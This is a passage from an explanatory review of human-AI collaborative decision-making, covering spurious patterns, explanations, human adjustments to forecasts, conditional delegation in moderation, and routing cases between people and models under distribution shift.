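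The wolf study gave people several advantages that these participants lacked. Snow is easy to see, and it appeared in the images where it led the classifier to a right or wrong answer. The classifier's two mistakes were strong clues, and 12 students had thought of the background before they saw any explanation. The researchers also asked students directly how the classifier told the animals apart, a question that a doctor with a waiting patient is unlikely to stop and consider. Some students might have changed their answers only because they were asked twice, and the study had no control group to check this. It also didn't include a sound classifier, so it can't show how many students would have blamed the background when it didn't matter.

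Together, the two studies suggest that explanations are better at helping people confirm a spurious pattern they already suspect than at helping them discover a new one. Automated methods have the same weakness. *Mask of Truth* notes that techniques for finding biases in medical images often look for a single type and rely on prior knowledge of it. Designers could therefore give people a list of possible spurious patterns to check. A language model can draft the list, as the UNMASK system does for text, and experts can add patterns that come from how a hospital or court collects its data.

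### What people bring to an explanation

Chen, Feng and colleagues prove that an explanation derived only from the model can teach people what the model will predict, but that people need their own intuition to tell when it is wrong. In the marker example, the explanation can help a doctor see that the model relies on the marker, but the other three steps depend on what the doctor knows.

The researchers tested the role of intuition with 242 online participants, who predicted from a person's age and education whether that person earned more than $50,000. For some participants, they replaced the attribute names with "feature A" and "feature B", which removed most of the participants' reasons to doubt the model. These participants agreed with 70.6% of its predictions, compared with 54.3% for those who saw the real names.

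Seventy of the participants who saw the real names believed that education matters more than age and that income rises with both. They would expect a young person with a master's degree to earn more than $50,000, for example. Their agreement depended far more on the prediction than on the explanation:

| Prediction | Attribute highlighted as the reason | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| As they would expect | Education, which supports the prediction | 90.7% |
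| As they would expect | Age, which points the other way | 83.6% |
| Opposite | Age, which supports the prediction | 25.0% |
| Opposite | Education, which points the other way | 22.1% |

A strange explanation lowered agreement by 7 points when the prediction was the same, while an unexpected prediction lowered it by about 60. People mostly judged the prediction and gave some weight to the explanation. The profiles were artificial and had no true incomes, so the experiment shows what people accept, but not whether they were right to.

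Chen, Liao and colleagues examined this reasoning in more detail in a study of biographies and incomes. They asked 26 people, many of them experienced in machine learning, to think aloud as they worked with a model, and found three kinds of intuition that led people to override it.

The first concerned the answer itself. One participant knew that truck drivers who haul private goods can earn a lot, and so ignored a prediction of low income. When people had no strong view of the answer, they examined the explanation more closely and tended to accept the prediction if they found nothing wrong.

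People also had intuitions about particular attributes. One participant noticed that the model had used the word "university" in a biography but missed "adjunct", and concluded that the person was not mainly a professor. Such intuitions could also lead people to justify a doubtful prediction. When the model predicted "professor" for someone whose biography contained medical words, the same participant accepted the prediction, reasoning that the person might be a professor of medicine. Some people used a third kind of intuition, about the limits of AI, to infer that a prediction was unreliable.

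Highlighted words could hinder participants. One complained that they made people "think less", and another scanned the colored words without reading the rest. The similar biographies, which had helped participants more, let them read the new biography first. A wrong prediction for a similar person also suggested that the model might be wrong again. Copying the correct profession of the most similar biography would have been right only 60% of the time, so participants had to reason about the examples to benefit from them.

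The success of these examples is consistent with the proof by Chen, Feng and colleagues, because the proof covers explanations derived from the model alone, and a similar case with its true answer adds information about the task. But if the similar cases all come from the training data, they may contain the same spurious pattern. In the scan example, the most similar training cases might all be marked patients who had the disease.

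People can check the answers to some tasks without knowing them beforehand. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives the example of a maze, where anyone who understands what counts as a valid path can check a proposed route. Nobody can similarly check a prediction that a defendant will miss a court date, so a judge who finds a flaw in the model's reasoning may still not know whether the defendant will appear.

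### Plausible mistakes and odd truths

People who rely on intuition accept spurious patterns that sound plausible and reject valid ones that sound odd.

| | Sounds plausible | Sounds odd |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | Older defendants are less likely to reoffend | Defendants charged with violent offenses comply more often with bail (probably valid among those released) |
| **Spurious** | A patient over 80 must have pneumonia | A marker on the scan means disease |

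People can tell by intuition that the first pattern is valid and the second is spurious. The word "Chicago" in a hotel review is harder to classify. It seems irrelevant to whether the reviewer is lying, but it may reflect how people describe a stay they invented. An explanation that helped people understand this could teach them something about fake reviews. If it only highlighted the word, they would probably dismiss a useful clue.

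Suppose 30 of a model's yes-or-no predictions rest on patterns that sound odd. Twenty of them rest on valid patterns, and 18 of those are right. The other 10 rest on spurious patterns, and 3 of those are right. The model therefore gets 21 of the 30 right. Someone who reverses all 30 because the patterns sound odd gets 9 right, even though this corrects 7 errors from spurious patterns. Reversing all the predictions that rest on odd-sounding patterns improves accuracy only if more than half of them are wrong.

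Chen, Feng and colleagues suggest showing people how accurate the model is when it relies on a given signal, for example that it is right 90% of the time when "Chicago" is important. People would then be less likely to reject valid patterns that seem odd. However, the accuracy should be measured on reviews of hotels in another city, because spurious patterns would also look reliable on a random split.

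### Practicing on errors and fixing the model

People might learn to question a model if they first practice finding its mistakes. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested this at Delft University of Technology by asking 234 participants to detect fake hotel reviews. Three of the four groups first did a debugging exercise with eight reviews. They saw the model's answer with its ten most important words highlighted, decided whether the answer was correct, and adjusted the highlighting where they thought it was wrong. After each review, they learned whether the answer was correct and which adjustments they had missed.

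The exercise did not make participants better at estimating the model's accuracy or at choosing when to rely on it. They relied on it less overall, probably because the model was wrong on four of the eight practice reviews but on only 20% of the reviews in the main task. The researchers had chosen the practice reviews to show both good and bad predictions without giving away the model's real accuracy. Participants who took the practice as representative would have concluded that the model was right only half the time.

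A general loss of trust raises both s, the share of the model's errors that people override, and f, the share of its correct predictions that they override. Only a rise in s relative to f shows that people are becoming more selective. Practice might work better if the designer explained that the cases were unusually difficult and grouped them by the pattern that caused the error. The choice of task was also an obstacle, because the researchers corrected the highlighting by hand, following written guidelines, but in a discovery task even they could not be sure which words should matter.

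In another experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, online workers improved a model by removing spurious patterns it had learned. The model classified messages from online discussion groups as being about Christianity or atheism. It was 94.0% accurate on a test set from the same groups but only 57.3% accurate on websites about the two subjects, because it relied on message headers and authors' names. A version trained without many of those features was 88.6% accurate on the messages and 69.0% accurate on the websites. Most workers who compared explanations of the two models chose the second, which was better on the websites, although a designer who looked only at accuracy on the messages would have chosen the first.

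Other workers saw explanations of the worse model and marked words for deletion, and the researchers retrained the model without those words. After three rounds and about 11 minutes of work in total, the model was much more accurate on the websites. The workers had no training in machine learning and did not know about the websites.

This succeeded partly because of the format. The workers had to recognize a bad pattern and judge it irrelevant, but retraining determined which cases it affected and what the better answers were. They could also tell whether a word had anything to do with religion, so the task was closer to emulation than bail prediction is. Age is harder to remove from an X-ray than a name is from a message, because it shows in the bones, the soft tissue and probably elsewhere. Still, a hospital might benefit more from asking a few experts to inspect a model before anyone uses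 it than from asking every doctor to catch the same flaw with each patient. Jabbour likewise recommends careful validation to find biased behavior before deployment.

### A test with a planted pattern

Researchers can find out where people fail by planting a pattern with known effects. Jabbour and colleagues used this method to measure diagnoses, and Adebayo and colleagues to measure opinions of a model as a whole. A fuller test would measure both in the same people.

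The researchers would add a marker to the training scans of patients with the disease and train a flawed model on the resulting dataset. As a control, they would train a sound model on the same scans without the marker. To check that only the flawed model relies on the marker, they can add it to scans that each model classifies as healthy and count how often the prediction changes to disease. Adebayo and colleagues called a model spurious if the prediction changed more than 85% of the time, and normal if it changed less than 10% of the time for every signal they tested. Some flawed models should rely on a plausible pattern and others on an odd one. The sound model should also use a valid pattern that looks odd, so that people who reject every odd-looking pattern do badly.

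The test cases should include marked patients both with and without the disease. Otherwise, participants could score perfectly on marked scans by always rejecting the prediction. The researchers would randomly assign people to work alone, with predictions, or with predictions and explanations, and would give each person in the last two groups only one of the models. Another group could get sound predictions with scrambled explanations. If people respond to these explanations as they do to real ones, they probably aren't using the content. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* used this check in ten cases, pairing a model's insulin doses with explanations whose reasons the researchers had shuffled, without telling the clinicians.

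The researchers would score detection by asking participants what the model relied on and where it would fail. They would ask only after the last case, because asking earlier could make participants suspicious. Raters who don't know which model a participant saw would judge the answers. The detection score is the share of people who name the marker after seeing the flawed model, minus the share who name it after seeing the sound one. If the shares are 60% and 25%, the score is 35 points, and reporting only the 60% would hide many false alarms. Participants could also mark the predictions they would distrust in a new set of scans, which would test whether they know which predictions the pattern makes unreliable.

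Correction needs its own score, from the cases that the marker leads the flawed model to get wrong:

recovery = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy with prediction only) / (accuracy alone − accuracy with prediction only)

Suppose people score 70% on these cases alone, 50% with the flawed predictions, and 58% when they also see explanations. The explanations recover 8 of the 20 lost points, or 40%. Suppose also that 60% of people named the marker. If they scored 66% and the others scored 46%, then people who missed the pattern account for 9.6 of the remaining 12 lost points, and a clearer explanation might help. If both groups scored 58%, noticing the marker made no difference, and people need help working out what to do about it.

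The sound model shows what the explanations cost. If they raise accuracy by 8 points on the spoiled cases but lower it by 2 points on all other cases, because people reject more correct predictions, the net effect in points is

8q − 2(1 − q)

where q is the share of spoiled cases. The explanations would then improve decisions only if the pattern spoiled more than a fifth of the cases.

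## Helping people correct by the right amount

A doctor who notices that a model relies on a spurious marker still has to decide how far to move away from its prediction. When the prediction is a number, the decision has a simple form:

final answer = model's prediction + adjustment

The best adjustment moves the model's prediction to the best estimate anyone could make from the available information. Suppose a model has no data from days with a street festival and forecasts that a shop will sell 100 tubs of ice cream every day. The best estimate is also 100 on an ordinary day but 120 on a festival day, so the best adjustments are 0 and 20 tubs. A manager who knows that the forecast is sometimes too low, and so adds 10 tubs every day, is 10 tubs away from the best estimate each time.

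The cost of that habit depends on how common festivals are. The table gives the average distance from the best estimate, in tubs.

| Manager's rule | Festival on half of all days | Festival on one day in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Never adjust | 10 | 2 |
| Add 10 every day | 10 | 10 |
| Add 5 on ordinary days, 15 on festival days | 5 | 5 |
| Add 20 on festival days only | 0 | 0 |

When festivals are rare, say one day in ten, even the manager who adds 5 tubs on ordinary days and 15 on festival days does worse than one who never adjusts. The unnecessary 5 tubs on each of the nine ordinary days add more error in total than the 15 tubs remove on the festival day.

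### Warnings and endorsements

*Warnings and Endorsements* (DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people make this mistake. The researchers expected what they call naïve adjusting, in which people change a model's predictions by similar amounts on familiar and unfamiliar cases. In an online experiment, participants adjusted an algorithm's predictions for only familiar cases, only unfamiliar cases, or both. On average, those who saw both ended up 143% to 176% further from the best prediction than those who saw only one kind, or about 2.4 to 2.8 times as far away.

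Participants who saw only unfamiliar cases could settle on one adjustment and repeat it, and they came much closer to the best prediction. The main difficulty therefore seems to be changing the adjustment from case to case.

A second experiment added messages about individual cases. Warnings marked cases whose attributes were unusual for the training data, and endorsements marked cases whose attributes were typical. Warnings brought participants 35% closer to the best prediction on average, endorsements 28%, and both together 49%. If every unusual case carries a warning, people can already infer that a case without one is typical, so an endorsement adds no information. Adding endorsements still helped, which suggests that the messages also remind people to think about the adjustment.

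The messages did not solve the problem. If the percentages carried over from the first experiment to the second, people who got both messages would still be 24% to 41% further off than people who saw only one kind of case. At the ice cream shop, a 49% reduction would leave the manager off by 5.1 tubs instead of 10. That would be better than never adjusting only if festivals fell on more than about a quarter of days.

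The third experiment tested "fringeliers", the researchers' term for cases whose attributes lie just outside the range of the training data, like the 24-year-olds in the bail data. A warning about such a case could do harm, because the model may still predict it well, and a person who responds with a large adjustment would overshoot. The researchers found that warnings and endorsements still helped when fringeliers were present.

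Like the monitoring software described earlier, a warning based on unusual attributes would miss a change such as a court's new text reminders. It also doesn't show people whether to adjust up or down, or by how much. A designer could add to the warning that the model's forecasts for past festivals were 20 tubs too low on average, but anyone with that information could correct the model directly. People's adjustments are most useful before there are enough outcomes to correct the model this way.

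Getting closer to the best prediction may also improve accuracy only slightly, because outcomes vary for reasons nobody can predict. Suppose the shop's sales typically differ from even the best estimate by 30 tubs. The typical (root mean square) error is then 31.6 tubs for a manager who adds 10 every day and 30 for one who adjusts perfectly. Cutting the first manager's deviation from the best estimate by 49% lowers the error only to 30.4. With so much noise, a manager could watch sales for months without learning which adjustments helped. *Human judgment*, a textbook chapter on demand forecasting, points out that noise makes errors inevitable for both people and algorithms, and that people may lose trust in an algorithm because of these errors.

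General warnings give people less information for correcting an AI's errors. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked people to classify images of tissue from imaginary patients by whether dark or light cells were more common. People could do this well alone, but the AI made the same kind of mistake repeatedly. Participants told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time followed fewer of its bad suggestions than participants told that it was right 80% of the time. A general warning about errors and bias also made people less likely to repeat the AI's mistake later, when they worked alone. But in the last experiment, people with the AI's help, including those who were warned, still made more errors than people who had never had it.

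People can't tell from a statement about average error which suggestion to reject and, as He and colleagues note, the statement may not hold for unfamiliar data.

### The direction and size of a correction

An adjustment can go in the wrong direction, or in the right direction by the wrong amount. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) describes both problems geometrically, representing the errors on a set of cases as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each case. For one ordinary day and one festival day at the shop, the model's errors are (0, −20), and the adjustments of the manager who always adds 10 are (10, 10).

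Let r be the arrow of the model's errors, d the arrow of the person's adjustments, and θ the angle between them. After the adjustments, the total squared error is

|r|² + |d|² + 2 · |r| · |d| · cos θ

Only the last term can lower the error, and it is negative only when θ is greater than 90°, which means that the adjustments on the whole oppose the model's errors. For any such angle, the best length for d is |r| · |cos θ|, and an adjustment more than twice that long does more harm than good. Even at the best length, an error of |r| · sin θ remains. Here is how this works out at the shop, where the model's squared error is 400:

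| Added on ordinary day | Added on festival day | Angle | Squared error left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 90° | 500 |
| 10 | 10 | 135° | 200 |
| 6.5 | 13.5 | 154° | 84.5 |
| 5.1 | 14.9 | 161° | 52 |
| 0 | 5 | 180° | 225 |
| 0 | 20 | 180° | 0 |
| 0 | 40 | 180° | 400 |

Adding 10 on both days halves the squared error, and no other equal adjustment does better. To improve further, the manager has to treat the two days differently. The rows with 6.5 and 5.1 apply the 35% and 49% reductions from the experiment on warnings and endorsements, which bring the angle closer to 180°. A manager who adjusts only on festival days has the direction exactly right, but adding 5 on those days leaves more squared error than adding 10 every day, and adding 40 is no better than leaving the forecast alone.

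Ferrario asks how best to mix a person's prediction with a model's. The person's prediction gets weight α and the model's gets 1 − α, so a fraction α of the person's adjustment enters the final answer. He trained a model on California house prices and generated artificial human predictions with adjustments of chosen angles and lengths. When the adjustments pointed the same way as the model's errors, or at right angles to them, the best weight for the human prediction was zero. When the adjustments opposed the errors but were too short, it was best to use the human prediction alone. Mixing helped only when the adjustments opposed the errors and were long enough.

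A designer can make the same calculation for real people, using past cases with known outcomes. Someone whose angle is near 90° needs help telling which cases require a correction. If the angle is good but the adjustments are consistently too small, feedback about their size may be enough.

Probabilities are harder to improve on by compromise. Suppose a model gives a defendant a 30% chance of missing court, a judge says 50%, and the defendant misses court. Any figure between the two is worse than the judge's. Ferrario proves that, for this reason, no such compromise can do better than whichever partner is closer on each case. That is a much stricter standard than complementary performance, which compares the team with each partner's average. Suppose two defendants both miss court. The model gives them probabilities of 90% and 30%, and the judge gives them 30% and 90%. Each partner has an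 average squared error of 0.25. Averaging their figures gives 60% for both defendants and an error of 0.16, which beats both partners. Always using the closer partner's figure would give an error of 0.01.

### Why people sometimes rely more on a worse model

People can also make smaller corrections when larger ones are needed. In *You'd Better Stop!* (Chiang and Yin, 2021), people relied on the model more when the inputs had shifted. But in the recidivism experiments by Liu and colleagues, people agreed with the model about 10 percentage points less often on unfamiliar defendants.

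The disagreement may arise partly because researchers measure different things. Agreement includes cases in which a person would have given the same answer without the model, whereas reliance is how far the model changes the person's answer. The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose a person's own answer matches the model's on 70% of familiar cases, and the person switches to the model's answer in 40% of the disagreements. Final agreement is then 82%. On unfamiliar cases, suppose the initial match falls to 50% and the person switches in half of the disagreements. Final agreement falls to 75%, even though the person defers to the model more readily. In the recidivism experiments, agreement also fell in groups that saw no predictions during the test, so some of the drop came from people's own answers.

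People's confidence may explain more of it. An unfamiliar case can make people doubt themselves as well as the model, and what they do depends on which doubt is greater. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that when people had no information about a model's performance, they relied on it more if it had agreed with them on cases they felt sure about. People could come to trust a model this way on easy, familiar cases and keep trusting it on unfamiliar ones, where they are less sure of their own answers.

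People also misjudge which cases are hard for a model. *Human Learning about AI Performance* (2024) reports an experiment in which participants earned money for accurately predicting whether an AI would succeed at a task. They relied strongly on how hard the task seemed for a human, and so overestimated how closely difficulty for humans matches difficulty for AI. A festival day is easy to predict for a shop manager who sees the posters, but impossible for a model that has no data on festivals. A manager who assumes the day is easy for the model too would adjust its prediction too little. Young defendants may have seemed hard to judge, which would have made participants more doubtful of the model's predictions.

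People sometimes give models too little weight. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that this happened mainly because people were overconfident about their own information. An experiment could separate these explanations by recording each person's answer and confidence before they see the prediction, and their final answer afterwards, on both familiar and unfamiliar cases.

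*Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (Chiang and Yin, 2022) tested whether a short lesson about machine learning helps. The study varied whether people received a lesson, whether it was interactive and how broad its content was, and measured how much people relied on the model in familiar and unfamiliar cases. Suitable lessons reduced excessive reliance among people who were good at the task. Weaker participants relied on the model as much as before, which makes some sense, since they might do worse without it.

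### Corrections at work

People who make predictions for a living often have information that the model lacks. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied workers who answer a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The workers use a risk score calculated from county records to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate. After the county introduced the scoring tool, a technical fault made it miscalculate some inputs, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low.

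The workers had started to take the scores into account, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overriding the tool required a supervisor's approval. They could notice that a score didn't fit without knowing about the fault, because they had heard what the caller alleged and could look up the family's history. Participants in the bail experiments saw only the seven attributes that the model also used, so they had no other information to check its prediction against.

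The fault was a natural test of whether people catch errors, but it differs from an ordinary distribution shift. The model was the same and only its inputs were wrong, so a worker who looked at the correct records could assess risk more accurately than the score did. If the relation between family history and risk had changed, the records would not have revealed the problem. The study also treats a score as wrong when it differs from the one the tool should have produced, which does not show that the worker was right about the child.

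Extra information helps only some people. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail judges who could override an algorithm, using methods that allow for the missing outcomes of detained defendants. When overriding it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of the judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better, and were more likely to use relevant information the algorithm lacked and less likely to overreact to striking events. All the judges had experience and could see the defendant, so access to more information can't by itself explain the difference.

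*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) covers more than 60,000 sales forecasts and outcomes from four companies. Software produced each initial forecast, and planners could adjust it for special circumstances, such as a promotion. In three of the four companies, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often made the forecast worse. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which suggests that planners were too optimistic.

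Large and small changes probably differ because planners make large changes when they know something specific, such as that a big customer has cancelled an order. This is the same kind of information as the broken leg. Small changes may often be attempts to improve a forecast without any new information. A company could therefore ask planners to name the event behind each change and leave the forecast alone when there isn't one.

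This advantage shrinks when the model already has the information. *Trust the machine!*, an article from Kühne Logistics University, describes a study of 30 million AI forecasts for a large European grocery retailer. Planners changed about 5% of the forecasts, but only half of those changes were improvements, and on average they did not increase accuracy. Planners tended to overcompensate for factors such as weather and discounts, which the AI system had already taken into account. If a model has raised its forecast from 100 to 120 because of a discount, a planner who adds another 20 for the same discount counts it twice and introduces an error. A list of the factors already included in the forecast might help planners avoid this, as long as it shows how much each one has changed the number.

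Checking forecasts also takes time. Finnegan McKinley warns in Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* that managers could waste energy scrutinizing AI forecasts instead of adding value from other sources of information.

Sudden market changes give planners a better reason to intervene, because past sales may include nothing similar. When Russia's invasion of Ukraine drove up fuel prices in 2022, the manager of a filling station might have known about a supply problem or a competitor's new price before the model had any data on it. But the manager had no comparable past to draw on either, and could know that a forecast was too low without knowing by how much. In *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, a field experiment on retail forecasts, Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023) treat uncertainty and how far ahead a forecast looks as the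 two critical influences on forecast accuracy. Both matter after a shock, when a manager may know what a delayed delivery will do to this week's sales but have little idea about sales in three months. The adjustment should therefore usually shrink as the forecast looks further ahead.

Companies can also learn from past interventions which new ones to question before they take effect. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues ran a field experiment on 32,000 products in 12 countries, in which employees could propose price changes. An algorithm predicted which proposals would do relatively badly, and the researchers blocked some of these at random. Blocking them improved results on average. Some bad corrections are therefore predictable, but the experiment covered only the proposals that looked worst, so it doesn't show that the company would do better without any human changes.

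## Deciding which cases go to the person

The company in the pricing experiment improved its results by blocking some of its employees' decisions. An organization can also decide beforehand which cases its employees handle and which it leaves to a model. Any such division depends on an assumption about future data, because the organization has to predict, before it knows the outcomes, where people will do better than the model.

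### Reviewing every case

In the simplest arrangement, a person sees every prediction and makes every decision. Nobody has to predict where the model will fail, but the person has to recognize the failures, and participants in the bail experiments showed little ability to do that. Reviewing everything also takes a lot of time. In a fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, participants spent an average of 47 seconds on each statement, so one person would need about 550 hours to check the 42,000 statements in the researchers' database.

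Reviewers may do better if they know where the model is weak. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) developed a way to produce guidance for them from past cases. An algorithm looks for groups of similar cases in which people rely on the model too much or too little, and a language model writes a description of each group, such as "highway during the night". The algorithm then finds cases outside the group that fit the description and cases inside it that don't, and the language model revises the description to account for them. People learn the descriptions in a short course. For each group, they judge an example, find out whether they and the model were right, and see how accurate people and the model usually are on such cases.

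The researchers tested the course on two tasks. Participants either looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs of roads or answered multiple-choice exam questions.

| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with the model | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with the model, after the course | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with the model and a recommendation on each case, no course | 81.4% | 69.8% |

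The course raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 points (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple tests) but had no effect on exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest this was because people knew much less than the model about the questions and found its written explanations convincing. The descriptions may also have been too vague. A driver can recognize a highway at night, but one exam description covered topics as varied as algebra, biology, public relations and statistics. Recommendations on individual cases, which resemble the warnings about unusual cases, did not help significantly on either task.

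Both tests used cases from the same datasets as the descriptions, so they don't show what happens after a distribution shift. Advice to ignore the model on highways at night could be wrong in a country with different road lighting, or after the developers update the model.

### Rules for where the model may act

When there are too many cases to review, people can decide in advance which kinds to leave to the model. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* tested this on the moderation of online comments, where single mistakes matter little but the volume is very high. Moderators on Reddit already use a tool that can report every comment containing a listed word. Under conditional delegation, a comment is reported only if it contains the word and the model also classifies it as toxic. This lets moderators list ordinary words such as "you", which would otherwise cause far too many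 comments to be reported. The model was good at telling when Wikipedia users wrote "you" as part of a personal attack.

The researchers trained the model on about 70,000 Wikipedia comments. They recruited 240 online workers and excluded six from the analysis for doing badly on simple practice questions. About half wrote rules for 23,000 other Wikipedia comments, and the rest for 22,000 Reddit comments, which were out of distribution for the model. Participants could search for a word and read the comments that contained it, and they had to submit at least ten words. They earned a bonus for toxic comments that their rules reported and lost the same amount for harmless ones.

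On each dataset, one group wrote plain keyword rules without seeing the model's output. A second group saw how the model classified each comment. A third group also saw highlights on the words behind each toxic classification. The fourth group saw all of this plus a list of the 15 words the model relied on most often across the whole dataset.

The main measure was precision, the share of reported comments that are toxic. On Reddit, the model's precision was just 0.58, or about two false alarms for every three correct reports, even when it reported only comments that it rated at least 93% likely to be toxic. Its F1 score fell from about 0.8 on Wikipedia to about 0.6 on Reddit. When the researchers tried a version of the model in a real Reddit community, the moderators asked them to shut it down because of the false alarms.

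| Precision of conditional delegation | Wikipedia | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with the model alone | Higher (p < 0.001) | Higher (p < 0.001) |
| Compared with plain keyword rules, averaged over single rules | Higher (p < 0.001) | No significant difference between groups (p = 0.864) |
| Compared with plain keyword rules, each person's rules applied together | Higher (p < 0.001) | Not higher, and lower for the group with the word list (p = 0.004) |

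On Wikipedia, combining the rules and the model therefore worked better than using either alone. The human side of this comparison was a keyword filter, though, and a moderator who read every comment might have done better. On Reddit, two slurs were such reliable signs of abuse that reporting every comment containing them worked better than consulting the model, which would have let some of the toxic ones through.

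The word list misled people on Reddit because it ranked words by how often the model relied on them, not by how often the model was then right. Most of the listed words made good rules on Wikipedia, but on Reddit only 6 of the 15 gave higher precision than the model alone. Participants with the list wrote rules faster than those who saw only the classifications, and chose many more of the words the model relied on, apparently without checking them carefully. The researchers' example, a common swear word that Reddit users also put in harmless comments, can't explain why the list did harm, because 58.6% of participants in each of these two groups chose it. A better example may be "idiot", another listed word that made a poor rule on Reddit, which was among the ten most popular choices only in the group that saw the list.

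The two datasets differ in more than familiarity. The researchers point out that they were in effect comparing a good model with a poor one, and that the workers may have known Reddit's language better than Wikipedia's.

Conditional delegation lets people adapt a model to a new community before it acts there, without labeled data. It assumes that later comments will resemble the ones they read, so someone has to recheck the rules when slang changes. It also requires people to recognize a correct classification, as moderators usually can with toxic comments. For a discovery task such as bail prediction, people would have to write the rules from past outcomes or a theory.

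### Automating the confident predictions

Agarwal and colleagues offer a method for deciding when to automate a yes-or-no decision and when to assist a person with it. It starts with the model's estimate x of the probability that the answer is yes. The estimate has to be calibrated, which means that 80% of the statements rated 0.8 really are true. If the organization follows the model, its accuracy on these cases is the larger of x and 1 − x. Let V(x) be the accuracy of people who see the estimate before they decide. The organization should automate a case when

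V(x) < max(x, 1 − x)

The researchers measured V(x) by asking 1,501 people to judge 30 statements each with the help of GPT-4o. On statements the model rated as completely uncertain (x = 0.5), people were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for the model. At x = 0.81, people were right about 79% of the time and would have been more accurate if they had followed the model. The best policy was to automate statements rated below 0.33 or above 0.69 and leave the rest to people. GPT-4o had no internet access, while participants reported using outside sources for 64% of the statements, which probably helps explain why they did better on the uncertain ones.

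From V(x) and the distribution of the model's estimates, the researchers calculated how accurate other arrangements would be:

| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Automate confident cases, people decide the rest with the estimate | 75.1% |
| Automate confident cases, people decide the rest without it | 74.8% |
| People decide everything with the estimate | 73.5% |
| Automate everything | 73.3% |
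| People decide everything with one of three signals (likely false, uncertain, likely true) | 73.2% |
| People decide everything without the estimate | 67.3% |

They then tested all of these except full automation on new participants, and each result was within 1.6 points of the prediction. Once the confident cases were automated, showing people the model's estimate for the remaining cases made no significant difference. But if a person has to make every decision, seeing the estimate adds about 6 points, and a three-level signal helps almost as much.

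The method can be reused when the model changes, because V(x) describes people. The researchers estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, the best policy would still leave a substantial but much smaller share of statements to people, but would be barely more accurate than full automation. This assumes that people would do as well on the statements GPT-5.6 Sol is unsure about as they did on those GPT-4o was unsure about. They might do worse if only the hardest statements remain.

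This policy can fail under distribution shift because a model may be confident and wrong. In the invented example of the scans, a model calibrated at the first hospital has 95% confidence in every answer, so the policy would leave every scan to it. At the second hospital, the model would be just as confident but right only half the time, and the policy would still send no scans to the doctor, who is more accurate there. A language model's stated confidence can mislead a designer in the same way. Agarwal and colleagues note that a designer can recalibrate the model as the data slowly change. With enough confirmed diagnoses from the second hospital, the recalibrated estimate would be 0.5 for every scan, and the policy would send them all to the doctor. Until those diagnoses arrive, it would keep leaving the scans to the model.

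### Learning to defer

A designer can instead train an algorithm, called a router, to send each case to either a person or the model. This approach is known as learning to defer. In its basic form, the algorithm uses past cases with known outcomes to find the routing that maximizes the sum over all cases of

d(x) · (H − C) + (1 − d(x)) · M

Here x is the information in the file, and d(x) is the probability of sending the case to a person. H is 1 if the person is right and 0 if not, M is defined the same way for the model, and C is the cost of the person's time. Suppose people are right on 80% of one type of case and the model is right on 70%. The router should send these cases to people if C is 0.05, but to the model if C is 0.15.

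*Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues, 2023) extended this to decisions such as which interest rate to offer a borrower, where the records show only the result of the rate that was offered. The method estimates how a model's choices would have turned out from past cases in which people made the same choice, and gives more weight to choices that people rarely made. If loan officers offered a low rate to one in five similar applicants, each applicant who got it counts five times in the estimate for a model that always offers the low rate. The estimate is reliable only if the records include everything that influenced both the officers' choices and the results. Bail records fail this condition when a judge detains someone because of an unrecorded threat made in court.

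The designer can train the model first and the router afterward, or train both together. Joint training lets the model specialize in cases that people find hard, even if it becomes worse at others. On a labeling task with answers from 18 real workers, the total reward was 53.8 for people alone, 66.5 for the model alone, 77.1 with a separately trained router, and 79.2 with joint training. A router can also choose between individuals. When five people annotated biomedical texts, the total reward was 270.4 with a router that accounted for their individual strengths and 250.3 with one that treated them as interchangeable. The first router sent no texts to the annotator who was right only 64% of the time.

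The router is also a model trained on past data, so it can fail under distribution shift for the same reasons as the prediction model. It has learned which cases people used to handle better. A router trained at the first hospital would leave every scan to the model, and nothing in its training would make it stop at the second. Joint training may make such mistakes more harmful, because it can leave the model weak on the cases meant for people.

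### Sending unusual cases to a person

Gao and colleagues therefore added an out-of-distribution detector in front of the router. It compares each new case with the training data and sends the unusual ones straight to a person. The table shows total rewards, which can be compared only within a row.

| Test | People | Model | Joint router | Joint router with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data, small shift | 1,821 | 5,090 | 5,322 | 5,253 |
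| Artificial data, large shift | 1,821 | 2,555 | 2,654 | 2,978 |
| Trained on street numbers, tested on handwritten digits | 34,835 | 30,098 | 35,109 | 35,120 |
| Trained on handwritten digits, tested on street numbers | 43,066 | 6,083 | 19,912 | 43,066 |
| Biomedical texts, smallest training set | 425 | 347 | 327 | 425 |

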